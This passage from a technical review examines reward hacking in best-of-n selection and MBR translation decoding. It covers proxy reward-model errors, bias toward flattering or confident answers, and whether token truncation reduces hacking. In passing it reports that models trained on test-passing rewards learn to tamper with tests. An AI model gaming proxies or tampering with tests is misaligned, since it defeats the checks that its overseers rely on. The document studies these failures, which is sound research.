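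Gui and colleagues prove a sounder version, in which the curve of true reward against n never has more turning points than the curve of true reward against proxy rank. The four patterns are therefore the only ones if the proxy-rank curve has at most one turning point. This matters to anyone who stops increasing n when performance drops. That rule finds the best n if there is a single peak, but in the example it would stop at n = 1 and miss the higher accuracy at n = 200.

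Khalaf and colleagues tested their ideas on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, sampled at temperature 1 with top-k set to 50. Top-k had already truncated the distribution the candidates came from, so any KL measured from that distribution leaves out the effect of top-k. When they reversed the proxy's ranking among the best responses, the true reward rose and then fell. This confirms that errors at the top of the ranking are enough to cause reward hacking, but it doesn't show that real proxies make such errors.

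A second experiment used trained proxies with only 44 million parameters, some of them trained on preference labels with 25% noise. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model provided the "true" scores. In some runs the true reward peaked and then fell. Where the proxy scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all. The researchers also propose HedgeTune, a method for estimating the hacking threshold from responses with known true rewards.

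### A bound that combines coverage and error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward best-of-n gives up compared with some better way of answering, such as one that always answers correctly. They call the difference regret and prove an upper bound on it. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is:

regret ≤ R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

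Here N is the pool size, R is the highest possible reward, and ε² is the proxy's average squared error on responses from the sampler. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of a response's probability under the better method to its probability under the sampler, averaged over responses from the better method. If the sampler is correct 1% of the time and the better method draws only from those correct responses, keeping their relative probabilities, every ratio is 100 and so is C. A high C therefore means that the sampler covers the better method's responses poorly. The bound applies once N is at least a constant multiple of C × log(R/ε).

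The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the better method's. The second term rises because selection gives more weight to the proxy's errors. The table shows the trade-off for R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.001, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.

| N | Coverage term | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
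| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

The square root comes from a limit on best-of-n, which can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the sampler. In the worst case, it puts as much of that extra probability as possible on the responses with the largest errors, and the average error of the selected response reaches about √N × ε.

The outcome is often much better than the bound. If one response in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, ε is 0.01 and the error term at N = 100 is 0.1, but the chance that the pool contains such a response is only 1%. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any N there are cases where the regret grows roughly as √(N × ε²), so no general guarantee for best-of-n can do much better.

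The best N is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so it is smaller when coverage is better and larger when the proxy is more accurate. Even with the best N, best-of-n can do worse than a more cautious rule using the same proxy, such as the researchers' own InferenceTimePessimism.

Decoding settings affect both terms, because C and ε depend on the sampler. A setting that makes good responses more likely lowers C. If truncation removes a response that the better method needs, C becomes infinite and the bound gives no guarantee against that method at any pool size. The proxy's average error can also change because each sampler weights responses differently, so an error measured at temperature 1 may not hold at another temperature.

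### Four reward models on the same problems

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on the GSM8K mathematics problems with four language models and four reward models. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single answer, when the reward model chose from 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini | Phi-3-Small | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | −3.1% | −12.1% | −4.4% |
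| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +1.2% | +22.5% | +11.5% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +5.7% | +58.3% | +27.4% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +5.9% | +63.7% | +30.5% |

OASST is the smallest of the four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters. When it was used to pick answers from larger and larger pools, accuracy rose and then fell, until all four language models did worse than with a single random answer. OASST's scores for the chosen answers kept rising, which is part of the definition of reward hacking.

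ArmoRM, the largest reward model, showed little sign of hacking on these problems. On one problem examined in detail, its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one. Choosing the highest score from a large enough pool will then always give a right answer, even if the model misjudges many other responses. This is an example of the contest between tails that Yano and colleagues describe, and here the scores of correct responses reach higher. However, this is only one problem, and a gain at 8,192 candidates does not rule out a higher peak in a smaller pool.

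The outcome also depended on the task. With Phi-3-Mini, choosing by OASST's scores lowered accuracy on GSM8K but made no clear difference on the harder MATH problems (+3.3%, with a standard error of 4 points). With Mistral-7B, it lowered accuracy on MATH by 20%.

Huang and colleagues sampled about 20,000 responses per problem at a temperature of 1 and drew their smaller pools at random from these responses. They do not mention truncation. Their comparisons vary the language model, reward model, task and pool size, but not the temperature.

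## Does truncation remove the responses that fool the proxy?

The belief that cutting off unlikely tokens makes selection safer rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A proxy makes its largest errors on responses unlike those in its training data.
2. Such responses are improbable under the language model.
3. Truncating tokens removes improbable responses.
4. Truncation removes few good responses.

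If all four assumptions hold, truncation lowers the share of responses that fool the proxy and still leaves the selector plenty of good ones. The argument depends on all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The best evidence that proxies err on unfamiliar responses comes from "caution", a method that Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, developed to reduce reward hacking in best-of-n. It reverses an older technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning program for reaching situations it predicts badly. Caution turns the same prediction error into a penalty:

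1. Sample responses from the language model to a set of training questions. These count as typical, and nobody has to mark them right or wrong.
2. Pass each response through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting numbers, called features.
3. Train a second network, the error model, to predict those features.
4. For a new response, compute the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. It is small for responses like the typical ones and tends to be large for others.
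5. Subtract the prediction error from the reward and choose the response with the highest result.

cautious reward = proxy reward − λ × prediction error

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question at a temperature of 1, and a small OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the error model only on answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), but also tested it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size and at the largest.

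| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak with caution, compared with almost 8 points with the reward alone. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and returning the most familiar response worked better.

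On one GSM8K problem, the Caution penalty moved the response with the highest reward, which was wrong, from first place to 996th out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The response works through the problem in numbered steps but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it arrives at 50 pounds instead of 100. On another problem, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th place to first.

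The laundry answer also lacked the final line that the prompt required. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, so some of the gain may come from format rather than reasoning. The MATH-500 scores also suggest this, because other small open models score around 40% or more on that test.

The penalty has to measure how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model, because a general measure of novelty missed most of the mistakes. When the error model learned to predict the features of a randomly initialised network rather than those of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same strength and 71.2% without a penalty.

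Yu and colleagues criticise stricter forms of pessimism, in particular the InferenceTimePessimism rule of Huang and colleagues, which keeps the distribution of chosen responses close to the sampler. They argue that the rule penalises all unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them wrongly, and so rejects some that are better. It prevents the decline but seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The same criticism applies even more strongly to truncation, which doesn't use the reward model at all and so excludes responses however high their reward would be.

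The results support the first premise but leave the second untested, because caution measures familiarity from a response's features, not from its probability under the language model. All the candidates were sampled at one temperature, and the comparisons did not vary truncation. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, but they assume that the proxy is exactly right about familiar features and can be wrong only about unfamiliar ones, so the proof is not evidence that real proxies behave this way.

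### Errors on familiar responses

Some proxies are unreliable on ordinary responses too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, including an OpenAssistant DeBERTa model like the one in the caution experiments. They sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. The DeBERTa model preferred the right answer no more often than chance. Both answers in a pair were ordinary samples, averaging less than 200 words, so unfamiliar text can't have caused the failure.

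The training data can even cause the errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in widely used reward models to features that differ between the preferred and rejected responses in their training data. A reward model can learn to reward the feature itself, and will then misjudge responses that closely resemble its training examples. Further training on pairs in which the response with the feature is labeled as worse reduced average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

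### Rare answers and higher temperatures

No published study seems to have measured how a reward model's accuracy changes with the probability the language model assigns to a response. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Fixing the Broken Compass*. They sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each problem, they took the wrong response with the highest reward and counted how often its final answer appeared among the samples. On most problems it appeared fewer than five times, and common wrong answers seldom got the highest reward.

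This count fits the idea that rare responses fool the proxy, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all wrong responses have rare answers. If a pool contains 30 wrong responses with 30 different answers, the highest-scoring wrong response must have a rare answer, however the reward model scores them.

Li and colleagues also varied the temperature and found that best-of-n accuracy fell steadily as it rose, with both language models. For Qwen2.5-3B, majority-voting accuracy and coverage stayed about level up to a temperature of 0.9, so the pools still contained right answers, but the reward model picked them less often. The wrong answers also became more varied, which the researchers think explains the drop. Each pool may also have contained fewer right answers, which coverage doesn't measure, but the stable voting results make a large fall unlikely.

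If rare wrong answers were the main problem, discounting them should help a great deal. Weighted voting does this by adding up the rewards of all responses with the same final answer. In five runs on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 68.6%, compared with 65.2% for best-of-n, and each average had a margin of error of about 3 points. Di and colleagues got a similar gain on the same test by discarding rare answers.

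There is some evidence that reward models do worse on the candidates a higher temperature adds. This evidence concerns temperature and rare final answers, which are both different from unlikely tokens.

### Mistakes that are common

Every particular response of 600 tokens is extremely improbable, including the good ones. But a model may write long-winded answers half the time without ever repeating one, so the risk of reward hacking in best-of-n depends on the combined probability of all the responses that fool the proxy.

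Many known weaknesses of reward models involve common habits of this kind. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user by adding a wrong suggestion to questions the models otherwise judged correctly. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. A recent model with 8 billion parameters had the lowest rate, but another model of the same size had a rate of 58%.

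A confident tone had a similar effect. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five preferred the one without the hesitation. The DeBERTa model favoured wordy answers, while several newer models favoured concise ones and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy right one.

A response can agree with the user or sound confident without using an unlikely token. Chat models often agree with the user, and they open with "The answer is" more often than with "I'm not entirely sure".

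Training can also make a rare trick common. Suppose developers reward a model for passing tests. Programs that check for the test inputs and return the expected outputs may be rare at first, but once training has reinforced them, they are among the model's most likely responses, so truncation keeps them. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes tampering with tests as one of the behaviours that models learn in this way.

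Some selectors overrate text because it is likely. Likely text has low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared people's choices between two responses with those of language models acting as judges. All but one of the models clearly favoured responses with lower perplexity, and did so more strongly than people did. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found the same "familiarity bias" in GPT-4 when it compared the model's ratings of summaries with those of human experts.

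The evidence on reward models is weaker:

- *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single tokens as answers. On a prompt about the "best" thing, more frequent English words got higher scores from all ten models. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two.
- *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the output of the language model they were built from slightly higher than other reward models do.
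- Fein and colleagues compared rewards with how much more likely a response was under one language model than under others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

These correlations involve scores rather than errors, and most are small. Together with the results on judges, they still give no reason to assume that a proxy errs mainly on improbable responses.

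### When the hack is the likeliest response

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt: a hack with probability 0.5, a good response with probability 0.3 and a poor one with probability 0.2. The proxy scores the hack highest, followed by the good response and the poor one. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and rescaling these to sum to 1 raises the hack's probability to about 0.66. Keeping only the most likely response raises it to 1.

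The last two columns give the chance that best-of-n returns the good response.

| Sampler | Hack | Good | Poor | Good returned, n = 1 | Good returned, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 6.1% |
| Squared and rescaled | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 23.7% | 1.4% |
| Two likeliest responses | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% | 2.0% |
| Likeliest response only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

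If each response is a single token, squaring is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and the last two rows are top-k with k = 2 and k = 1.

With k = 2, truncation removes only the poor response, so it improves single answers. But in a pool of four, it cuts the chance of returning the good response by two-thirds, because rescaling shifts most of the poor response's probability to the hack, which the selector picks whenever it appears. A developer who compared settings by the quality of single answers would choose k = 2 and make selection worse.

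### What token truncation removes

An improbable response can consist entirely of tokens that pass the rule, so truncation can keep a wordy hack however long it is.

The same is true of rare final answers. If an answer depends on five token choices, each with a probability of 0.4, it appears in about 1% of responses. Li and colleagues would count it as rare in a pool of 128. Top-p at 0.95 keeps all five choices, because at most one token can rank above each of them, and that token has a probability of at most 0.6.

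The wrong laundry answer contains no strange words either. It halves the wrong quantity in the problem, and truncation would prevent this only if the model had given that choice a very low probability.

Finlayson and colleagues' guarantee against impossible tokens does not rule out responses that fool the proxy through flattery or confident errors, because both are common in real text.

La Rosa's experiments showed that truncation removes the incoherent text that high temperatures produce. If a proxy gives high scores to some of that text, truncation protects against that error. But at a temperature of 1 or below, many models produce little incoherent text even without truncation. Freitag and colleagues used human raters to test how truncation affects selected translations.

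Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, show that changing the truncation rule can change most individual responses with little change in average accuracy. They ran pairs of rules with shared random draws, so that both produced the same text until one drew a token that the other had removed. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 diverged within 1,024 tokens about 94% of the time. Across eight pairs of settings, with responses of up to 256 tokens, accuracy differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

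Those are accuracies of single answers. They are consistent with truncation replacing most responses with others of about the same quality, but which responses it replaces could still affect a selector that picks extreme scores.

### Good responses at risk

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives a simple example of truncation removing good text. After "My name", GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 therefore keeps only that word and removes "was" and "'s", which are also good English. The loss hardly matters if the user needs only one acceptable sentence, because it can start with "My name is".

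It matters more when few responses are right. Li and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B solved them in ten trial draws, then compared selection rules on pools of 128 responses. They used two reward models, one that scored complete answers and one that scored the reasoning steps.

| Problems | Majority vote | Reward for the answer | Reward for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
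| Easiest group (163) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| Second-easiest group (83) | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| Hardest group (133) | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |

In the hardest group, at most one of the ten trial answers was right. Voting seldom works there, but the reward models found three to four times as many right answers as voting did. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) also notes that at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, a reward model can pick out a rare correct answer even when few samples agree.

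A setting that removed rare answers would remove these gains along with the errors on easier problems. Token truncation may remove fewer rare correct answers than expected, since they can also consist of fairly likely tokens. Rare wrong answers can survive truncation for the same reason.

### How large the proxy's error can become

Even a proxy that is accurate on the base distribution has no guarantee of accuracy after truncation. With top-p sampling, the possible increase in its error follows from the size of the rescaling:

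1. As in the KL calculation, rescaling multiplies each kept token's probability by at most 1/p, so a response of L tokens becomes at most 1/p^L times as likely.
2. The expected squared error is the sum, over all responses, of a response's probability times the square of the proxy's error on it. Truncation sets some terms of this sum to zero and multiplies the others by at most 1/p^L.

For responses of up to L tokens, this gives:

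expected squared error with top-p ≤ (1/p^L) × expected squared error without it

With p = 0.95 and L = 100, the factor is about 169. The bound of Huang and colleagues uses the proxy's error on responses from the sampler, so its error term could be 13 times (the square root of 169) the value estimated from untruncated responses.

An extreme case reaches this limit. Suppose the kept tokens have a combined probability of exactly 95% at each of 100 steps. The responses that can still be sampled then make up 0.59% of the base distribution. If the proxy is wrong by 1 on all of these responses and exactly right on all others, its expected squared error is 0.0059 without truncation and 1 with it.

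If the errors are reversed, so that the proxy is exactly right on the responses that truncation keeps and wrong by 1 on the rest, truncation lowers the expected squared error from 0.994 to zero. The bound therefore shows that a small average error on the base distribution doesn't guarantee a small one after truncation, but it doesn't imply that truncation makes proxies less accurate.

Real text is unlikely to come near a factor of 169. Most steps have one nearly certain token, and Khanbayov and Kurban found that the combined probability of the kept tokens is usually close to 1. If it is 99% at every step, the factor for 100 tokens is 2.7, and at 99.9% it is 1.1. Even these smaller limits are reached only if all of the proxy's errors are among the surviving responses. Longer responses raise the limit, and top-k has no fixed limit per step. In the earlier example with 200 equally likely names,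 keeping 40 of them multiplies their probabilities by five in one step.

Rescaling also raises the probability of some surviving responses more than others. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, argue that this effect worsens the trade-off between quality and diversity. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* tested versions of top-k and top-p that avoid it by keeping the relative probabilities of the surviving responses. With the Pythia models, these versions did worse than the ordinary rules in most configurations. The distortion therefore does not always harm text quality, but neither result shows how it affects a proxy's errors.

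### When truncation helps, does nothing or harms

Let q be the share of responses that fool the proxy. Suppose truncation removes a fraction h of these responses and a fraction r of all responses, measured by probability. If rescaling raised all the survivors equally, the new share would be:

q × (1 − h) / (1 − r)

Even if truncation removes many hacks, it lowers their share only if h is greater than r, meaning that it removes a larger fraction of the hacks than of the other responses.

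The table again uses the case where 1% of responses fool the proxy and 10% are correct. In that case, best-of-n returns a correct response 37% of the time from a pool of 100. Truncation now removes half of all responses and 40% of the correct ones, which raises the correct share from 10% to 12%.

| Share of hacks removed | New share of hacks | Correct response returned, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
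| 50% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 16% |

Truncation helps when the proxy's worst mistakes depend on unlikely tokens and enough good responses don't need those tokens. The clearest case is sampling at a high temperature with a proxy that overrates some kinds of incoherent text. The benefit grows with the number of candidates, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a rare hack.

Truncation does little when the model is nearly certain at most steps, because there is little probability to cut. It also has little effect on reward hacking when hacks and other responses lose the same share of their probability, even if it changes almost every text in the pool.

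Truncation does harm when the hack is a common habit, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident, because rescaling the remaining probabilities makes the hack more likely. It also does harm when every correct response needs a token that the rule removes, because no candidate pool can then contain a correct response.

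## Translation experiments that changed the sampler and asked human raters

A good test of whether truncation makes selection safer would change only the sampler, keep the model, selector and pool size fixed, and have people judge the results. Freitag and colleagues came close to this in 2023, using professional translators as raters. Truncation reduced the number of errors in the selected translations. But in most language pairs, raising the temperature improved the selector's metric while making the translations worse, even with truncation.

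### Choosing the translation closest to the others

Their selection method was minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, in which the score of candidate y is its average similarity to the whole pool of n translations:

score(y) = [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, yₙ)] / n

Here u is the metric, and researchers call the candidates pseudo-references because they stand in for human references. Suppose a pool contains three translations of a sentence about guards and a curfew, with these similarities.

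| Candidate | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "supervises the curfew" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| B: "monitors the curfew" | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| C: "watches the area" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

MBR decoding returns B. If the sampler had drawn C three times instead of once, C's average would rise to 0.82 and B's would fall to 0.74, so MBR decoding would return C. Freitag and colleagues keep such duplicates, which gives more weight to translations that the sampler produces often.

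Eikema and Aziz (2022), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, contrast this with returning the single most probable translation, which can be odd and unlike anything else the model is likely to write. An MBR winner has to resemble other translations in the pool.

Reranking, in which a metric scores each candidate against the source sentence without a reference, resembles best-of-n more closely than MBR decoding does. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) describe the two methods side by side in *When is more search useful?*. Reranking n candidates requires n scores, while MBR decoding requires about n² comparisons.

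The other difference is that a new sampler changes the pseudo-references as well as the candidates. Eikema and Aziz allow any method for drawing candidates but use ancestral samples as pseudo-references, because top-p samples gave biased estimates of a candidate's average similarity under the base distribution. Freitag and colleagues used the same samples for both purposes, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether a sampler helped by supplying better candidates or better pseudo-references.

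### Six samplers and four language pairs

An earlier paper, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), found that MBR decoding with the BLEURT metric improved human ratings of translations. Freitag and colleagues asked which sampler should supply the candidates. They used translation models with 581 million parameters, drew 1,024 translations of each sentence in a set of news articles, and used BLEURT to select among them.

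They tried many settings on English-to-German translation, chose six by their BLEURT scores, and used the same six for the other language pairs. Four to seven professional translators per pair then marked the errors. A major error counts 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so an average of 1 means the equivalent of one minor error per segment (usually a sentence).

Each cell in the table gives the BLEURT score (higher is better), followed by the human error score (lower is better). Beam search is the usual method without a metric. Here it extends the four most probable partial translations at once and returns the complete translation with the highest length-adjusted probability.

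| Source of the translation | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 0.02, T = 1 | 78.6 / 1.04 | 67.2 / 3.61 | 76.1 / 1.07 | 70.2 / 3.02 |
| Top-k, k = 10, T = 1 | 79.0 / 1.13 | 67.8 / 3.97 | 76.3 / 1.31 | 70.4 / 3.12 |
| Top-k, k = 50, T = 1 | 79.1 / 1.15 | 68.5 / 4.10 | 76.3 / 1.38 | 70.2 / 3.29 |
| Ancestral, T = 1 | 78.9 / 1.16 | 68.5 / 4.12 | 76.2 / 1.40 | 70.1 / 3.49 |
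| Top-p 0.9, T = 1.5 | 78.9 / 1.25 | 68.6 / 4.09 | 76.3 / 1.22 | 69.8 / 3.57 |
| Epsilon 0.02, T = 2 | 79.6 / 1.26 | 68.9 / 4.40 | 76.4 / 1.25 | 70.1 / 3.38 |
| Beam search | 74.4 / 1.36 | 61.9 / 4.77 | 74.5 / 1.43 | 65.8 / 3.61 |
| Human translator | 76.1 / 0.55 | 63.5 / 1.86 | 73.5 / 1.26 | 69.6 / 1.53 |

Comparing the four samplers at T = 1 isolates the effect of truncation. In all four language pairs, ancestral sampling had the most errors, followed by top-k with k = 50, top-k with k = 10 and epsilon sampling, which drops every token with a probability below 2%. Epsilon sampling reduced the error score by 10 to 24% compared with ancestral sampling. For English to German, the difference of 0.12 equals about one fewer major error per 40 segments. Epsilon sampling at T = 1 was significantly better than every other sampler in every pair, except top-k with k = 10 in Chinese to English.

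BLEURT scores mostly did not reflect this improvement. In three of the four pairs, the sampler that raters liked best had the lowest BLEURT score of the six.

The two epsilon rows show the effect of temperature alone, because both settings allow the same tokens at each step. Raising T from 1 to 2 increased the error score by 12 to 22%. BLEURT rose for three language pairs and fell by 0.1 for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting" and suggest that the high temperature exploits weaknesses in the metric.

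The evidence is strongest for the two pairs that translate out of English, where epsilon sampling at T = 2 had the highest BLEURT score but the worst human score of the six samplers. For German to English, it had the highest BLEURT score but the third-best human score, and the six BLEURT scores were within 0.3 points of one another. For Chinese to English, BLEURT scores matched the human ratings fairly well.

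Reward hacking usually appears when the pool grows, but here it appeared when the sampler changed and the pool stayed at 1,024. A higher temperature gave the selector a wider range of translations, including more that BLEURT overrated. A developer who tuned the sampler on BLEURT alone would have chosen epsilon sampling at T = 2 for English to German, which the raters ranked last of the six.

BLEURT also disagreed widely with the raters about the human translations. It scored them below the output of all six samplers in every language pair. Yet in three pairs, the raters gave them error scores about half those of the best sampler. The exception was German to English, where Freitag and colleagues say the human translation contains many errors.

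Selection with BLEURT still beat beam search in the human ratings for all six samplers and all four language pairs, so the metric's mistakes reduced the benefit of selection without cancelling it. The raters did not score single random draws from each sampler, so some of the improvement from truncation may come from a better pool overall rather than from fewer translations that BLEURT scores too highly.

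### Unlikely tokens in the raters' examples

Freitag and colleagues credit the improvement to the 2% threshold, and checked some of the major errors raters marked. One German sentence was about a security service monitoring the curfew. With top-k sampling, the selected translation was "A security guard keeps watch over the area", and with top-p sampling it ended in "the premises". The model had given "area" and "premises" probabilities below 2%. Epsilon sampling excluded both, and the selected translation was "A security guard supervises the curfew."

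Every major error in the three sentences they present contains at least one token below the threshold. The argument for truncation assumes that responses that fool a proxy are improbable and that truncating tokens removes them, and these examples support both premises. The errors are also fluent English, so truncation can remove more than gibberish.

However, three sentences are little evidence, and the check has no comparison group. Correct passages also contain unlikely tokens. The human translations were the least probable, yet they were the best in most pairs. To show that unlikely tokens indicate errors, the researchers would need to know how often such tokens appear in passages the raters left unmarked.

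This explanation does not fully account for the results at T = 2. No token in those translations had a probability below 2%, yet they contained more errors than the translations at T = 1. The additional errors must come from tokens that the rule allows, which a higher temperature selects and combines more often. Truncation removed only some of the mistakes that BLEURT overrates.

Eikema and Aziz had warned that bad translations might exploit peculiarities of a metric, but thought it unlikely that a translation model would give such translations much probability. In their experiments, which used pools of 30 to 405 ancestral samples and BEER, an older metric that does not use a neural network, BEER and a second metric rose together. They had no human raters for those tests. Their expectation also applies only to the model's own probabilities, which a temperature of 2 replaces with a much flatter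 distribution.

### Temperature and pool size

Freitag and colleagues also varied the pool size for English to German and scored the results with BLEURT. Lower temperatures worked best with small pools, and higher temperatures did as well or better with large ones. At 1,024 candidates, the best temperature they tried was 1.5 for top-p and 2 for epsilon sampling. The cool and warm samplers in the earlier two-prompt example show the same crossover.

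The human ratings suggest that BLEURT exaggerates the benefit of high temperatures. With 1,024 candidates, epsilon sampling scored highest on BLEURT at T = 2, but the raters preferred T = 1. Nobody rated the translations from smaller pools, so it is unknown which temperature raters would prefer for them.

Without the epsilon threshold, a temperature of 2 lowered even the metric.

| Sampler at T = 2, with 1,024 candidates | BLEURT |
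|---|---|
| Ancestral | 45 |
| Top-k | 65 |
| Top-p | 70 |
| Epsilon 0.02 | 79.6 |

Beam search scored 74.4 with no selection step, higher than three of the four samplers. BLEURT evidently gives low scores to badly damaged text, so this is not the kind of text it overrates. Part of the collapse may come from the pseudo-references. If most of the pool is gibberish, a good translation resembles few of the other candidates and gets a low average score, so MBR decoding may not select it. A reward model that scored each candidate separately would not have this problem.

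The useful pool size also depends on the sentence. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues drew 1,024 translations per sentence with epsilon sampling at a threshold of 0.5%. With TowerPlus-2B, a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while the others were still improving.

For MBR decoding, the best predictor of whether more candidates would help was usually how much the candidates already drawn varied in meaning. When the researchers expanded the pool from 8 to 256 candidates for only some sentences, they got larger gains by choosing the sentences with the most varied candidates than by choosing at random.

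These gains are in COMET, another learned metric, which MBR decoding also used to select translations. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to other metrics. This matters because BLEURT scores rose at T = 2 without a matching rise in human ratings.

### Selecting with several metrics

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied this problem directly with a much larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 translations per sentence with epsilon sampling and compared scores from many metrics with human ratings. Each metric overrated translations selected with that metric. Learned metrics also overrated translations selected with other learned metrics, so evaluating with a different metric doesn't fully solve the problem.

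In the human ratings, selecting candidates with an ensemble of metrics beat greedy decoding, which involves no choice among candidates, but selecting with a single metric did not. An ensemble can rank the candidates separately under each metric and then average the ranks, as in this invented example with three metrics.

| Candidate | Rank, metric 1 | Rank, metric 2 | Rank, metric 3 | Average rank |
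|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 60 | 50 | 37 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Metric 1 alone would select P, while the ensemble selects Q. Using ranks avoids having to convert the metrics' scores to a common scale. The method removes mistakes made by only one metric, but not mistakes they all share. Learned metrics probably share some mistakes, since they overrate translations selected using one another.

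Single-metric selection beat beam search in 2023 but did not beat greedy decoding in 2024. A stronger model in 2024 could explain the difference, because its greedy translations contain fewer errors for selection to fix, while the metrics are still sometimes wrong. But the experiments also used different pool sizes, metrics and baselines, so the cause is unclear.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how much a metric's score rises when that metric is used to select the translations. They used epsilon sampling to draw 256 German translations of each English sentence from a model with 418 million parameters. The table shows changes from a baseline without MBR decoding. BLEU, the third metric, counts word sequences that a translation shares with the human reference.

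| Metric used to select | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +7.4 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| COMET | +3.3 | +8.0 | −0.5 |
| BLEU | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.9 |

Each metric's score rose most when that metric was used to select the translations. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT scores more than twice as much as selecting with COMET did, and selecting with COMET raised COMET scores four times as much as selecting with BLEURT did. Two other versions of MBR decoding showed the same pattern.

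BLEU is a poor guide to translation quality. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German test, beam search had the highest BLEU score and the worst human score. Soetedjo and colleagues treat the falls in BLEU as damage to the translations. The 2026 results show that gains on the metric used for selection are inflated, but without human ratings they don't show that the translations got worse.

The researchers also warn that larger pools give the selector more chances to exploit a metric's quirks. Their experiment doesn't test this, because every pool had 256 candidates and only the number of pseudo-references varied. Going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references improved all six of their metrics under standard MBR decoding. More pseudo-references make each candidate's average score more reliable without adding candidates that might score higher than they deserve.

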